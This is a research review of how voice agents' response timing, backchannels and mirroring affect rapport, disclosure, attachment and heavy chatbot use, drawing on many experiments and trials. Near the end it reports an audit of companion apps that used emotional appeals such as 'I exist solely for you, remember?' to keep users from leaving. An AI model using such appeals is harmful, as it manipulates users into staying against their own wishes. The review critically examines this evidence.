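Contingency detection, the effort heuristic and usability can each explain why timing would matter, but they make different predictions about delays in speech. The usability explanation is simply that waiting is inconvenient. Tan and colleagues give the traditional rules of thumb for computers: a response within about 0.1 seconds feels immediate, one within a second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought, and after about 10 seconds the user's attention wanders.

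| Explanation | Under 1 second | About 1 to 2.5 seconds | Over 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contingency detection | The agent feels like a partner, if the reply isn't too early to be a response | The agent still feels like a partner | The feeling is weak, and further delay makes little difference |
| Effort heuristic | The answer seems shallow, especially to a hard question | The answer seems somewhat more considered | The answer seems thoughtful, until the wait looks like a fault |
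| Usability | The agent is convenient | The wait is a minor nuisance | The wait becomes steadily more annoying |

The 2.4-second limit for contingency detection comes from Movellan's model, which did not count later sounds as replies. Adults may have a different limit in conversation, and the model's limit was not measured from their responses to voice agents. Still, the general prediction is that delay matters most near the limit of what a listener expects, and little beyond it.

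The effort heuristic fits Tan and colleagues' results best, because it is the only one of the three explanations that predicts an answer will seem more thoughtful after 9 seconds than after 2. In speech, however, Maslych and colleagues found that longer delays made characters seem less competent. Their conversations involved simple tasks, such as checking into a hotel, which people don't expect to require much thought, so both results can be right. Separating the effect of difficulty from that of speech would require testing hard and easy questions in both media. Lavnikevich did this, but the differences she found were too small to settle the question.

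The results of Maslych and colleagues fit a usability explanation slightly better than one based on contingency detection. If people stopped sensing a partner after a delay of about 2.4 seconds, the characters should have seemed much less engaging at 4.0 seconds than at 1.5, and not much worse at 6.5. Instead, engagement with silent characters didn't reliably drop between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds, but did between 4.0 and 6.5. This isn't decisive, because the experiment might have missed a drop between 1.5 and 4.0 seconds, and adults might still sense a partner after longer delays.

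Neither explanation fits the results for fillers well. If contingency detection were the reason, a "hmm" during the wait should restore some of the feeling of talking to a partner, because it is a response to the user. It made the wait seem shorter but didn't reliably make people feel more absorbed. If usability were the reason, a loading icon should help too, by showing that the character has heard the question and is working on an answer, but it didn't. Perhaps people mind the wait itself more than not knowing what is happening, or they already assumed that an answer was coming.

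Comparing the two fillers also helps to separate the effects of social cues from those of practical information. Both signalled that the character was working on a reply, but only the "hmm" imitated a person thinking. After 6.5 seconds, characters that had said "hmm" seemed quicker than those with an icon, but people didn't reliably rate them as more competent. The comparison therefore gives some evidence that a human-like cue changes how people experience a wait, but no clear evidence that it makes them think the agent is more capable.

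Users' learned expectations may matter as much as the length of the delay. Tan and colleagues cite work by Riemer and colleagues suggesting that once people are used to a system's speed, an unexpectedly fast or slow response can reduce their confidence. A contingency detector tuned by experience would produce this effect, but so would a reasonable suspicion that the system has a fault. Expectations may also explain why, in a five-day companion chatbot study that Lavnikevich reviews, younger adults were more satisfied with instant replies and older adults were more comfortable with delayed ones.

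These experiments leave out the comparisons that matter most for current voice agents. None compares a spoken reply after 0.4 seconds with the same reply after 1 second, though developers now compete over differences of that size. None uses a yoked control. All of them vary only what happens after the user stops talking, so they can't show whether an agent's timing matters more while the user is still speaking.

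## Do backchannels and mirroring make people like an agent more or tell it more?

In *Listeners as Co-Narrators*, Bavelas, Coates and Johnson (2000) studied how a listener's backchannels affect the speaker. They asked pairs of strangers to tell each other about a close call, such as a skiing accident or a nearly lost term paper. They distinguished generic responses, such as a nod or "mhm", which would suit almost any story, from specific ones, such as looking worried when the speaker describes a truck rolling over.

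In the first experiment, with 39 pairs, some listeners had to count the days until Christmas while their partner talked. During the first minute, attentive listeners averaged about 13 generic responses and 4 specific ones, while those who were counting averaged about 6 and 0.3. Raters who could see only the storyteller judged how well each story was told. Stories told to attentive listeners averaged 3.10 out of 5 and stories told to those who were counting averaged 2.15, although the plots were about equally good.

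The storytellers knew about the counting, however, and may have seen no point in making an effort. In the second experiment, with 24 pairs, they knew only that their partner would be listening for something. Half the listeners pressed a hidden button whenever they heard a word beginning with "t", so they had to attend to every word but not to the meaning. Their specific responses fell from 2.2 a minute to 0.08, while their generic responses fell by only about a fifth. The stories were worse again, especially at the end. Endings were scored for up to three faults, such as a choppy pace or rambling, and averaged 2.25 faults with the listeners who pressed the button and 0.40 with ordinary listeners. One skilled storyteller described running from a falling tree that clipped his foot, got a slight nod and a smile, and then rambled on, doubting aloud whether the story was exciting.

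Bavelas and colleagues report that the distracted listeners timed their generic responses well, even though they weren't following the story. So a person can produce a good "mhm" without understanding, much as a machine might, but that doesn't seem to be enough to keep a story going. The researchers think the storytellers faltered because they got so few specific responses. They couldn't test this statistically, because a duller story also gives the listener less to respond to.

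The kind of backchannel may also influence what a speaker says next. *Addressee backchannels steer narrative development* (Tolins and Fox Tree, 2014) reports that storytellers tend to move on to a new event after a generic backchannel and to say more about the last event after a specific one. A user who mentions her manager would probably go on to what happened next after a generic "mhmm", but might say more about how he treated her after a specific "oh no".

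More recent research on listening offers little evidence about the effect of "mhmm" itself. In the first study of *High-quality listening behaviors linked to social connection between strangers*, 300 students each talked for ten minutes with a trained assistant playing a stranger. The assistants reported more warmth and felt more "in sync" with students who asked more follow-up questions or did more to show that they had understood. Coders deliberately left out "yeah" and "mhmm", which the paper treats as weaker evidence of listening because people can use them to pretend. A second study, of small talk, used a broader rating that included backchannels, and higher ratings also went with greater warmth. But the rating also covered paraphrasing and open questions, so it doesn't show how much the backchannels contributed.

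### A listener that understands nothing

Jonathan Gratch and his colleagues at the University of Southern California built the Rapport Agent, an animated listener that responds to how people speak and move without processing what they say. It nods when the speaker gets louder, asks a question or reaches a point where her pitch suggests a response is due. It also copies her nods, head shakes and changes of posture. It gives no audible feedback such as "mhmm", but its nods serve the same purpose.

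In an early test, reported in *Can virtual humans be more engaging than real ones?* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007), 46 people watched a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon and described it to a listener. People who spoke to the Rapport Agent talked for 190 seconds and used 481 words on average. Those who spoke to a character whose movements followed a random script talked for 94 seconds and used 273 words, with more "ums" and broken-off words per second. Those who spoke to another person face to face talked for 102 seconds.

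The researchers took the length of the stories as a sign of engagement, but people didn't report more rapport with the responsive agent than with the other listeners. The comparison is also weak evidence about timing, because the scripted character never nodded and the difference could have come from the nods themselves, whenever they occurred. The researchers didn't assign people to the three conditions at random, since they added the face-to-face group to data from an earlier experiment.

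Gratch, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents*, then tested timing separately. Speakers watched two clips from a sexual harassment training video and retold them to a listener. The Rapport Agent responded as usual to 24 speakers. Another 24 saw a replay of the movements it had made for an earlier speaker, so they got the same kind of feedback about as often, but timed to someone else's speech. For 20 more, the character reproduced the head movements and posture of a real person listening to them, and the last 20 talked to someone face to face.

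| Average rating or count | Responsive agent | Mistimed agent | Real listener's movements | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport (0 to 8) | 5.04 | 4.79 | 4.46 | 5.53 |
| Likeable (0 to 7) | 4.15 | 4.67 | 4.55 | 4.63 |
| Trustworthy (0 to 7) | 3.65 | 4.56 | 4.40 | 4.89 |
| Distracting (0 to 8) | 2.62 | 3.64 | 4.15 | 2.45 |
| Words spoken | 345 | 403 | 353 | 319 |

None of the differences between the responsive and the mistimed agent in this table was statistically reliable. With 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. But people rated the responsive agent lower on liking and trust than the mistimed one, the opposite of what we would expect if good timing raised those ratings. They also trusted the responsive agent reliably less than they trusted a person they could see.

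A comparison of 12 pairs of speakers, in which both members of each pair saw the same sequence of movements, gave some evidence that timing matters. Speakers with the mistimed agent used more words (459 against 299) and produced more "ums" and unfinished words (22 against 12). Much of the second difference arose because they talked more, since these averages work out to about 4.8 stumbles per hundred words against 3.9 for the other speakers. They also said "um" more often per minute. Only four of about twenty measures showed reliable differences, and the difference in word count only just reached the usual threshold.

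It is also unclear what the extra words mean. In the cartoon experiment, the researchers interpreted longer stories as a sign of engagement. Here, people told longer stories when the feedback was mistimed, and the researchers took this as evidence that timing matters for rapport. Both interpretations could be right. People may talk longer because they are enjoying themselves or because they suspect the listener hasn't understood, so a word count alone can't show that an agent has made people want to talk to it.

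Speakers found the character that reproduced a real listener's movements reliably more distracting and less helpful than the Rapport Agent, even though a person really was listening. This result most strongly challenges the idea that people can sense genuine attention. The researchers suggest that real listeners often responded with facial expressions, which the character couldn't show, while the Rapport Agent always responded with its head or body. Visible signs of listening apparently helped speakers more than a real listener whose responses they often couldn't see.

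### When the control condition does harm

The replayed movements are a yoked control, like those used with infants. Almost nothing changes except the timing of the nods, so of the backchannel experiments described here, this one comes closest to testing contingency detection in adults.

Comparing well-timed nods with mistimed ones can mislead, because a mistimed nod can do harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate their rapport with a character at 5 if it never nods, 5 if it nods at the right moments and 4 if it nods at the wrong ones. Comparing only the last two would suggest that good timing adds a point, when in fact bad timing takes one away. The infant experiments had less of this problem because a mistimed beep from a furry object doesn't mean anything, whereas people read meaning into a nod or "mhmm" even when it's mistimed. If a user says "maybe I'm just bad at my job"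 and the agent murmurs "mhmm" because its responses are timed to someone else's speech, it sounds like agreement.

A third group with no feedback would separate the two effects. The cartoon experiment had a similar group, but it used a different story and measured rapport differently, so its results can't substitute for those of the missing group.

Another difficulty is that the speakers believed they were watching a human listener's movements. A speaker needs no special detector to conclude that a listener who nods at the wrong moments isn't paying attention. Users of a voice agent know they aren't talking to a person. They might dismiss a mistimed murmur as a technical fault, or it might still put them off.

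Bad timing also seems to affect some people more than others. Kang, Gratch and colleagues (2008) analyzed the same experiment further in *Does the Contingency of Agents' Nonverbal Feedback Affect Users' Social Anxiety?* They found that more socially anxious speakers felt less rapport and more embarrassment with the mistimed agent, and thought they had told the story less well. Because the participants were the same, this doesn't independently confirm that timing matters. But if anxious users watch closely for signs of disapproval, an average across all users could hide a larger effect on them.

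### Do people tell a murmuring machine more?

Liking an agent and confiding in it are different outcomes, and disclosure matters because users could reveal things they would otherwise have kept private. The experiment closest to today's voice agents is *Alexa as an Active Listener* (Cho et al., 2022). According to *A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025), people in that experiment felt more emotionally supported and disclosed more about themselves when Alexa devices produced backchannels.

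These backchannels were "pseudo-random", which complicates the case for contingency detection. If murmurs that don't depend closely on the user's speech are enough to make her open up, she may be responding to the friendly sounds themselves, whatever their timing. Pseudo-random timing isn't necessarily bad, though, since a system could choose at random among suitable pauses. A study by Hae Won Park and colleagues, which Tran and colleagues also describe, suggests that timing does matter. Children preferred a robot that gave attentive backchannels to one that gave them regardless of what the children were doing. That comparison has the same weakness as the Rapport Agent's, because the children may have disliked the badly timed backchannels more than they liked the attentive ones.

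In an experiment by Tran and colleagues, a talking robot with an animated face asked 60 people nine increasingly personal questions, from whether they would like to be famous to which relative's death would disturb them most. With a third of them, the robot only asked the questions. With another third, it also backchannelled while they answered, choosing "uh-huh", "oh wow!" or "oh no..." to match the emotional tone of what they had said. With the rest, it backchannelled and, after each answer, paraphrased what they had said and acknowledged the feelings in it.

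| Measure | Questions only | With backchannels | With backchannels and tailored replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seemed to pay attention (mean, out of 4) | 2.45 | 2.60 | 3.40 |
| Number of utterances (median) | 249 | 499.5 | 625.5 |
| Depth of feelings disclosed (median, 1 to 3) | 1.44 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| Facial expressiveness (median, 0 to 100) | 17 | 44 | 43 |
| Trust (median, out of 5) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

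Backchannels alone barely changed whether people felt the robot was paying attention. The tailored replies made a clear difference, which fits the earlier finding that storytellers need responses to the content of what they say. One person who got only backchannels said the robot's interjections were awkward and that it didn't seem to pay attention. People who also got tailored replies were more forgiving of badly timed backchannels.

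The results for how much people said are less clear. The median amount doubled with backchannels, but people varied so much that the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.064). With only 20 people in each group, this suggests an effect but doesn't establish one. The groups didn't differ reliably in how deeply people disclosed information, thoughts or feelings. A separate test for a steady rise across the three conditions found one for information and feelings, though both results only just reached significance. The tailored replies could have produced most of that rise, so this test can't show that backchannels alone made a difference.

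Backchannels did make people's faces far more expressive. The researchers call this engagement, but the robot also made facial expressions and gestures when it backchanneled, so people may have been smiling back at it. The researchers didn't test the sounds alone, so the experiment can't show whether a voice agent without a face would have the same effect.

Trust and closeness didn't differ reliably between the groups, and median closeness was only 2 out of 7 in all three. The nine questions came from a longer set designed to bring strangers closer together, and the researchers suggest that a longer conversation might have had a larger effect. In this first meeting, the robot got people to react visibly, and perhaps to talk more, without making them feel closer to it.

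### What does "mhmm" assert?

Whether a backchannel misleads a user depends on what she takes it to mean. If "mhmm" means only that the listener knows the speaker hasn't finished and wants her to go on, an agent that has detected that the user is still talking can say it truthfully. But Bavelas and colleagues say generic responses like this also signal general understanding, and OpenAI describes its own agent's backchannels the same way. A specific response such as "oh no" further suggests that the listener has grasped why the event was bad.

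*DuplexAct* (October 2026) tested how well 14 speech models' backchannels matched what the models did next. In one part of the test, each model listened to someone speaking and had to give a brief response at the right point without taking over. Some points called for agreement, such as "yeah", and others for doubt, such as "hmm?". When a model succeeded, GPT-5.4 judged whether its later speech fitted the response. For example, a model that had expressed doubt might be expected to ask about the unclear point.

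Most models hardly backchannelled. Raon-SpeechChat, which its developers had trained specifically to backchannel, did so suitably at 31% of the test points, and no other model exceeded 7%. When Raon-SpeechChat succeeded, its later speech fitted the backchannel only 43.5% of the time, so a user who treated the backchannel as a sign of what it would say later would have been wrong more often than right. These percentages imply 400 test points, 124 suitable backchannels and 54 fitting continuations.

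The other models' follow-through scores mean very little. GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 100%, but apparently based on a single backchannel. The test is also harsh on the first step, because many of its test points come from real conversations where the listener happened to murmur but another good listener might have stayed silent. A low score may therefore reflect a reserved model or an incompetent one. The benchmark didn't include GPT-Live, which OpenAI advertises as able to backchannel.

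The benchmark also reversed the roles, with the user murmuring while the model talked. When the user's "hmm?" suggested that she was lost, the models usually kept talking, as they should, but simplified their explanation only 5.7% of the time. When "I see" or "yeah" suggested that she had heard enough, they shortened it only 4.5% of the time.

People can produce empty backchannels too, as the listeners who counted words showed, but a person who isn't following usually fails to wince or gasp at the right moment. A model can attach "oh no" to any sentence that sounds negative, as the robot in the experiment by Tran and colleagues did, so a specific response from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same response from a person. What the agent says next is better evidence, and people in that experiment seemed to rely on it.

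### Copying the user

The Rapport Agent both nodded at people and copied their movements, so its results don't separate the effects of backchannels from those of mirroring. Gratch and colleagues drew on research by Tanya Chartrand and John Bargh. In one of Chartrand and Bargh's 1999 experiments, people liked a stranger more if the stranger had discreetly copied their posture and mannerisms. To show that copying also makes people like a machine more, an experiment has to vary the machine's copying and little else.

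Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee tested mirroring in 2005 with a virtual character that tried to persuade people. Gratch and colleagues, who took their yoked design from this experiment, report that the character was more persuasive when it copied the listener's own head movements after a four-second delay. The experiment is therefore also a test of contingency. Persuasion is closer to trust than ratings of rapport are, because people who are persuaded have changed their minds about something. But the result doesn't show that they trusted the character too much, because that depends on whether its argument was good.

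The four-second delay makes the result hard to explain with a detector like Movellan's, which has a limit of 2.4 seconds. Perhaps adults accept longer delays for movements than for sounds. Or they may respond to a character because it makes the same movements they do, no matter how late.

The effect may also be unreliable. Gratch and colleagues cite a 2006 thesis by Winslow Burleson, who tried similar mirroring in a computerised learning companion and found no significant difference on a number of measures. A later analysis suggested that the effect depended on the user's gender, but it was chosen after seeing the data, which makes chance patterns easy to find. *Can Virtual Human Build Rapport and Promote Learning?* (Wang and Gratch, 2009) found that a virtual human's nonverbal feedback established rapport but didn't improve learning. Learners who felt more rapport were more confident in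 their own abilities, and more confident learners got better results, but either link could run the other way.

A voice agent without a body can copy only speech, and the evidence on copying speech is even thinner. *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions* (Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) cites a robot experiment by Shogo Nishimura and colleagues in which matching the rhythm of the user's speech in real time increased rapport and engagement. If other researchers can replicate this result, it would be the most important one for designers of voice agents, because the machine adapted its voice as the person spoke.

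In Hackney and colleagues' own experiment, "user-agent synchrony" means a match in personality. The voices didn't adapt to anyone, so the experiment is less relevant than its title suggests. The researchers used AI to clone the voices of four people, the most and the least extraverted man and woman from an earlier study. 146 students listened to these voices reading a five-minute text about job burnout.

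Overall, students didn't like a voice more when its extraversion was closer to their own. Among those who first heard an introverted voice, the more extraverted students liked it better, the opposite of what a preference for similarity would predict. This result was exploratory and needs repeating. The choice of voice mattered more, at least among the female voices. The extraverted woman's voice scored 3.35 out of 5 for likeability, and the introverted woman's scored 2.79. But there was only one speaker of each type, so the students may have preferred the extraverted woman's voice for reasons unrelated to personality. The researchers suggest that a two-way conversation, with a voice that adjusts as it goes, might build more rapport.

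It is unclear whether companies design their commercial voice agents to mirror users. A developer could presumably instruct GPT-Live to slow down when the user does, and a model trained on recordings of people could learn some mirroring without anyone intending it. Neither possibility is evidence that a company has deliberately built mirroring into its agent, or that users would like the agent more if it mirrored them.

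## Do these effects grow into attachment or heavier use?

Attachment takes longer to form than a preference. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, cite research suggesting that a relationship with a chatbot takes about a week of regular contact to form, but almost all the experiments on delays, nods and murmurs lasted a single session. Other researchers have followed chatbot users for weeks or months. The whole argument is still weakest here, because none of the long studies described here varied only an agent's timing, so they can't show whether a quicker or more attentive agent makes people more attached to it.

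The long studies tested whether voice, warmth or frequent use leads to attachment. If none of them does, a half-second difference in delay probably doesn't either.

### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to talk about personal matters (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal matters, or anything they liked. The 981 people who finished produced more than 300,000 messages.

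Both voices ran on Advanced Voice Mode, the turn-based system that came before GPT-Live, so neither was full-duplex. Written instructions made the neutral voice professional and distant, and the engaging voice more expressive in tone and content. Because the two voices presumably had about the same delay, comparing them tests the effect of warmth, not timing. Voice and text differ in timing, but also in nearly everything else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of timing.

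Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (compulsive use that does harm). The paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that voice users did better than text users who spent the same time with the chatbot. Negative numbers in the table mean less loneliness, dependence or problematic use than with text.

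| Result in the first version | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per day | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| Loneliness, for equal use | Baseline | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence, for equal use | Baseline | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use, for equal use | Baseline | −0.03 | −0.04 |

According to the first version, these advantages shrank as people used the chatbot more. Heavy users of the neutral voice saw less of other people and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Journalists and researchers could therefore read the paper as showing that voice is beneficial in moderation but harmful when used heavily.

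The revised version, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of the condition people were assigned to. The meaning of "for equal use" explains the difference. The researchers assigned people to voice or text, but people chose how long to talk, and those assigned to voice spent longer.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can mislead. Suppose people type to the chatbot for 4 minutes a day in an ordinary month and 6 in a bad one. Talking takes everyone 2 minutes a day longer, so voice users spend 6 and 8 minutes. Suppose also that the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. If you compare people who used it for 6 minutes a day, you are comparing text users having a bad month with voice users having an ordinary one, so voice will seem to protect people from loneliness.

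This may not fully explain the original results, but it would have biased them in the direction the researchers found. Comparing everyone by assigned group avoids the problem because random assignment spreads the bad months evenly across groups. The revised conclusion therefore better reflects the effects of voice.

The trial still doesn't rule out that voice can make people attached. The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and nearly 70% had never used its voice mode before. The researchers first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed any attachment that formed quickly. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports that 2,539 people originally joined the trial. If those who disliked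 their version were more likely to drop out, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

### Did heavy use do the harm?

People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in both the first version and the revision. In the first version, they were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano point out that these associations were small.

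The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so heavier use could be either a cause or a symptom of loneliness, a question Fang raises in AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*. The analysis accounted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events that could affect both loneliness and use. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

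Another weakness of the link with problematic use is that the questionnaire includes questions about excessive use, so people who use the chatbot a lot will tend to score higher whether or not it harms them. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign how much people use the chatbot, for instance by asking some to talk to it for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

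In an exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more emotionally dependent on it. Better timing might therefore increase dependence if it raised trust, but the single-session experiments give little sign that it does. Depending on a chatbot may also lead people to trust it more.

### Who gets emotional with ChatGPT?

Phang and colleagues also studied ChatGPT use outside the trial. They used a language model to check 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024 for 25 kinds of emotional cue, such as a user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name. Most kinds appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text.

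These users had chosen whether to talk or type, and the pattern was much less clear in the trial, where the researchers assigned voice or text. The text version of ChatGPT showed emotional cues more often than either voice version. The engaging voice showed more than the neutral one, as instructed, but users didn't consistently show more emotion in return. Much of the difference on the platform therefore probably came from who chooses voice and what they want to talk about. However, the trial may have understated the effect of voice, since most participants had a set topic and all of them expected to be paid.

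The same data allow a rough comparison of fast and slow voice agents, because ChatGPT then had two voice modes. Standard, the original cascade, took about five seconds to reply by Agora's later measurements, and Advanced took a little over one. Advanced conversations contained slightly fewer emotional cues than Standard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if fast replies made people treat an agent as someone to confide in.

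This is weak evidence against an effect of timing. Phang and colleagues suggest that people weren't yet used to Advanced Voice Mode because it was so new. The two modes also differed in more than delay, and people who wanted a long personal talk may have preferred the one they knew. Still, this is the only comparison in these studies between a slow and a fast voice agent in everyday use, and the result isn't what the exploitation claim would predict.

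Phang and colleagues then followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode for up to three months. Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed most of the emotional cues. A small minority showed them in more than half of their conversations. Among users with at least 14 days of activity, the fitted trend in each person's share of emotional conversations was flat or falling for most and rising for a few.

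So heavy use did not usually become more emotional. But users entered the study on a day when they were among the top 1,000 for messages sent. For some, that may have been an unusually intense time, and their use might have become calmer afterwards for that reason alone. By the time the researchers started to watch, some users may already have formed whatever bond they were going to form.

In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of either heavy or ordinary users considered ChatGPT a friend. Heavy users were slightly more likely to do so, and slightly more distressed by changes to its voice or personality. An average over all users could easily hide strong attachment in a few. If timing mainly affects those few, a study would need to recruit them deliberately or use a very large sample to detect the effect.

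### Three weeks with a companion or Wordle

Guingrich and Graziano studied Replika, which is designed for companionship and so might have stronger effects than ChatGPT, which isn't. They randomly assigned 183 people to text with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 who finished did so on an average of 6.6 days a week. The two groups didn't differ reliably in loneliness, social health or how they said the activity affected their relationships. The Replika users reported wanting company and support more after one and two weeks, but the difference had disappeared by the end.

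Four weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they were still doing their assigned activity. Of the 65 people who answered in each group, 14 (22%) had continued with Replika after the trial and 40 (62%) with the word games. Replika was therefore the less habit-forming activity. This counts against the idea that anyone who spends three weeks with a responsive machine will have trouble leaving it. But these participants were paid to try a companion, so people who seek one out may still become strongly attached.

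People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their social lives, usually a positive one. Part of this pattern may reflect how people answer questionnaires, because people who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported a larger effect from the games. How humanlike Replika seemed was also unrelated to people's scores on a separate scale of social health. The pattern is therefore only tentative evidence that humanlike timing would increase the effect on people's social lives.

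Earlier trials that Guingrich and Graziano review had mixed results. In 2021, Croes and Antheunis had 118 people talk to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. People liked it less and told it less about themselves over time. In 2025, Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89 people to use a modern chatbot in a social and emotional way every day, while 60 others carried on as usual. Over five weeks, the first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it. This suggests that regular emotional conversation with a capable chatbot can probably produce some attachment. However, the participants were following instructions to talk about their feelings, and the study didn't test timing.

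### A year with a companion

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, studied people who had already chosen to use Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters and other personas. They surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using the app. Among the 331 still using it, the number who described some form of companionship in their own words had risen from 173 to 217.

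People who used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later. They also tended to use it more intensively by then, to use it more for companionship, and to tell it more about themselves. People who came mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than those who came for other reasons, though one would expect them to be if companionship were what kept people on the app.

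People who remained heavily engaged had somewhat lower well-being. In the statistical model, spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this difference. The link was very small, with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this route for each additional standard deviation of engagement. Because the researchers measured engagement, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, the results could look much the same if people's well-being had fallen first, leading them to withdraw from others and turn to the app.

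According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, a study by Folk and Dunn found that people who felt emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and that people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. The order of events makes it more plausible that use does some harm, though something else in people's lives could have caused both. By contrast, PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study that found talking to Replika can relieve loneliness.

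It also isn't clear how much attachment depends on the details of a companion's design. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to chat once a week with a chatbot the researchers built without any particular character. At first, people saw it quite differently from their own companions. From the third week, their views of the two began to converge, and how they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw the new one.

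These users seem to have already had a way of relating to chatbots, which they could apply to almost any chatbot after a few conversations. If so, small adjustments to timing may matter less than who is using the agent. The researchers conclude from their wider survey that responsiveness contributes to companionship, along with technical ability. But they didn't vary how quickly the chatbot replied, so this could just mean that people value a chatbot that answers what they said.

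### Can a machine be too easy to love?

People may become attached to AI companions because they exaggerate the qualities that make a good partner. Exaggerated features can have a similar effect on animals. A nesting oystercatcher, for example, will try to sit on an artificial egg much bigger than its own. The bird's preference for large eggs usually serves it well, but here it leads the bird to sit on a fake.

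De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, draws a similar idea from attachment theory, which holds that people have an innate system for seeking a protective figure when upset. They try to stay close to that figure, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and rely on its support to explore the world. De Freitas finds signs of all four in users of AI companions, though he considers the evidence for the last tentative.

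Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. They also expected to mourn its loss more than that of any other technology, though less than that of a pet. ChatGPT users, however, ranked ChatGPT below all their human relationships. The Replika ratings come from people who had chosen to use it, so they don't show how easily others would become attached. De Freitas also cites an experiment in which texting a companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, which doesn't fit well with the idea that companions stimulate social detectors more strongly than people do.

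Timing has a small place in this theory. De Freitas thinks reciprocity, which he defines as the ability to respond contingently, is one of the features that strengthen attachment. But he treats it as something a partner either has or lacks. People and pets have it, and so does a companion that answers slowly. The features that set companions apart from people in his comparison, such as constant availability, don't depend on how fast they reply.

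De Freitas makes two explicit predictions, and both concern companions that appear to need care rather than timing. He expects more attached users to find it harder to leave when a companion acts distressed. He also expects that feeling responsible for a companion, not just seeking comfort from it, will help explain why some people replace human company with it.

These predictions build on an audit of five companion apps, all of which used emotional appeals when people tried to say goodbye, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" In a sample of the general population, such appeals made people stay longer. They depend on timing because the app has to recognise when someone is about to leave, but their effect comes from what the companion says.

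The theory supports conflicting predictions about timing. If timing works like the oversized egg, attachment should keep growing as an agent becomes faster and more attentive than any person could be. If people have instead learned what to expect from other people, attachment should be strongest when the agent's timing is close to human, much as the infants in Bigelow's work responded most to strangers who were about as responsive as their mothers.

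Attachment theory also suggests that an unreliable agent might produce more clinging than a reliable one. De Freitas notes that when a protective figure responds inconsistently, people can become anxious and seek more closeness and reassurance. If this applies to voice agents, a company that made its agent's timing more consistent would be reducing the problem. However, the theory is about whether someone offers support when it's needed, and none of these studies shows that an irregular delay of a second or two feels like that kind of unreliability.

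If timing leads to attachment, it probably does so by making people feel heard. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, feeling heard explained much of the relief from loneliness that an AI companion provided. A well-placed murmur might strengthen that feeling, and the effect could build up over many conversations. But in work by Tran and colleagues, murmurs alone did little to make a robot seem attentive. De Freitas and colleagues also found that the relief lasted through a week of daily use but did not grow from one session to the next.

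### What minutes of use can show

Engagement metrics would be the easiest way for a company to see whether better timing brings people back, but longer use may not mean stronger attachment. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 42% longer each day than people with text, although the revised analysis found no reliable difference in emotional dependence between the groups.

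Listening takes longer than reading, which could explain much of that 42%. A 300-word answer takes two minutes to hear at 150 words a minute, but a little over one minute to read at 250. Someone using voice could therefore ask the same questions and get the same answers as someone using text, yet appear to be a much heavier user. This explains less well the difference of about 36 seconds a day between the two voices. People may have enjoyed talking to the engaging voice more, or it may just have given longer answers.

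Better timing can also make conversations shorter. If an agent cuts its delay from 3 seconds to 0.8, a conversation with 20 replies takes 44 seconds less if nothing else changes. If the average session stays the same length after such an improvement, people are fitting more talk into it. Frequent interruptions make conversations longer because users have to repeat themselves, so a frustrating agent can have longer sessions than a good one.

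Counting messages instead of minutes causes a different problem. Phang and colleagues point out that people may put several questions in one typed message but ask them one at a time when speaking. A full-duplex agent makes counting even harder, because researchers have to decide whether a brief response such as "mhmm" counts as a message.

Return rates avoid these problems but don't show why people come back. Most of the word-game players in Guingrich and Graziano's trial kept playing after the researchers stopped paying them, though presumably few had become attached to the games. People also return to a voice agent because it reminds them of appointments or helps them practise Spanish. Evidence of attachment has to come from other measures, such as whether people turn to the agent when they are upset or grieve when it changes.

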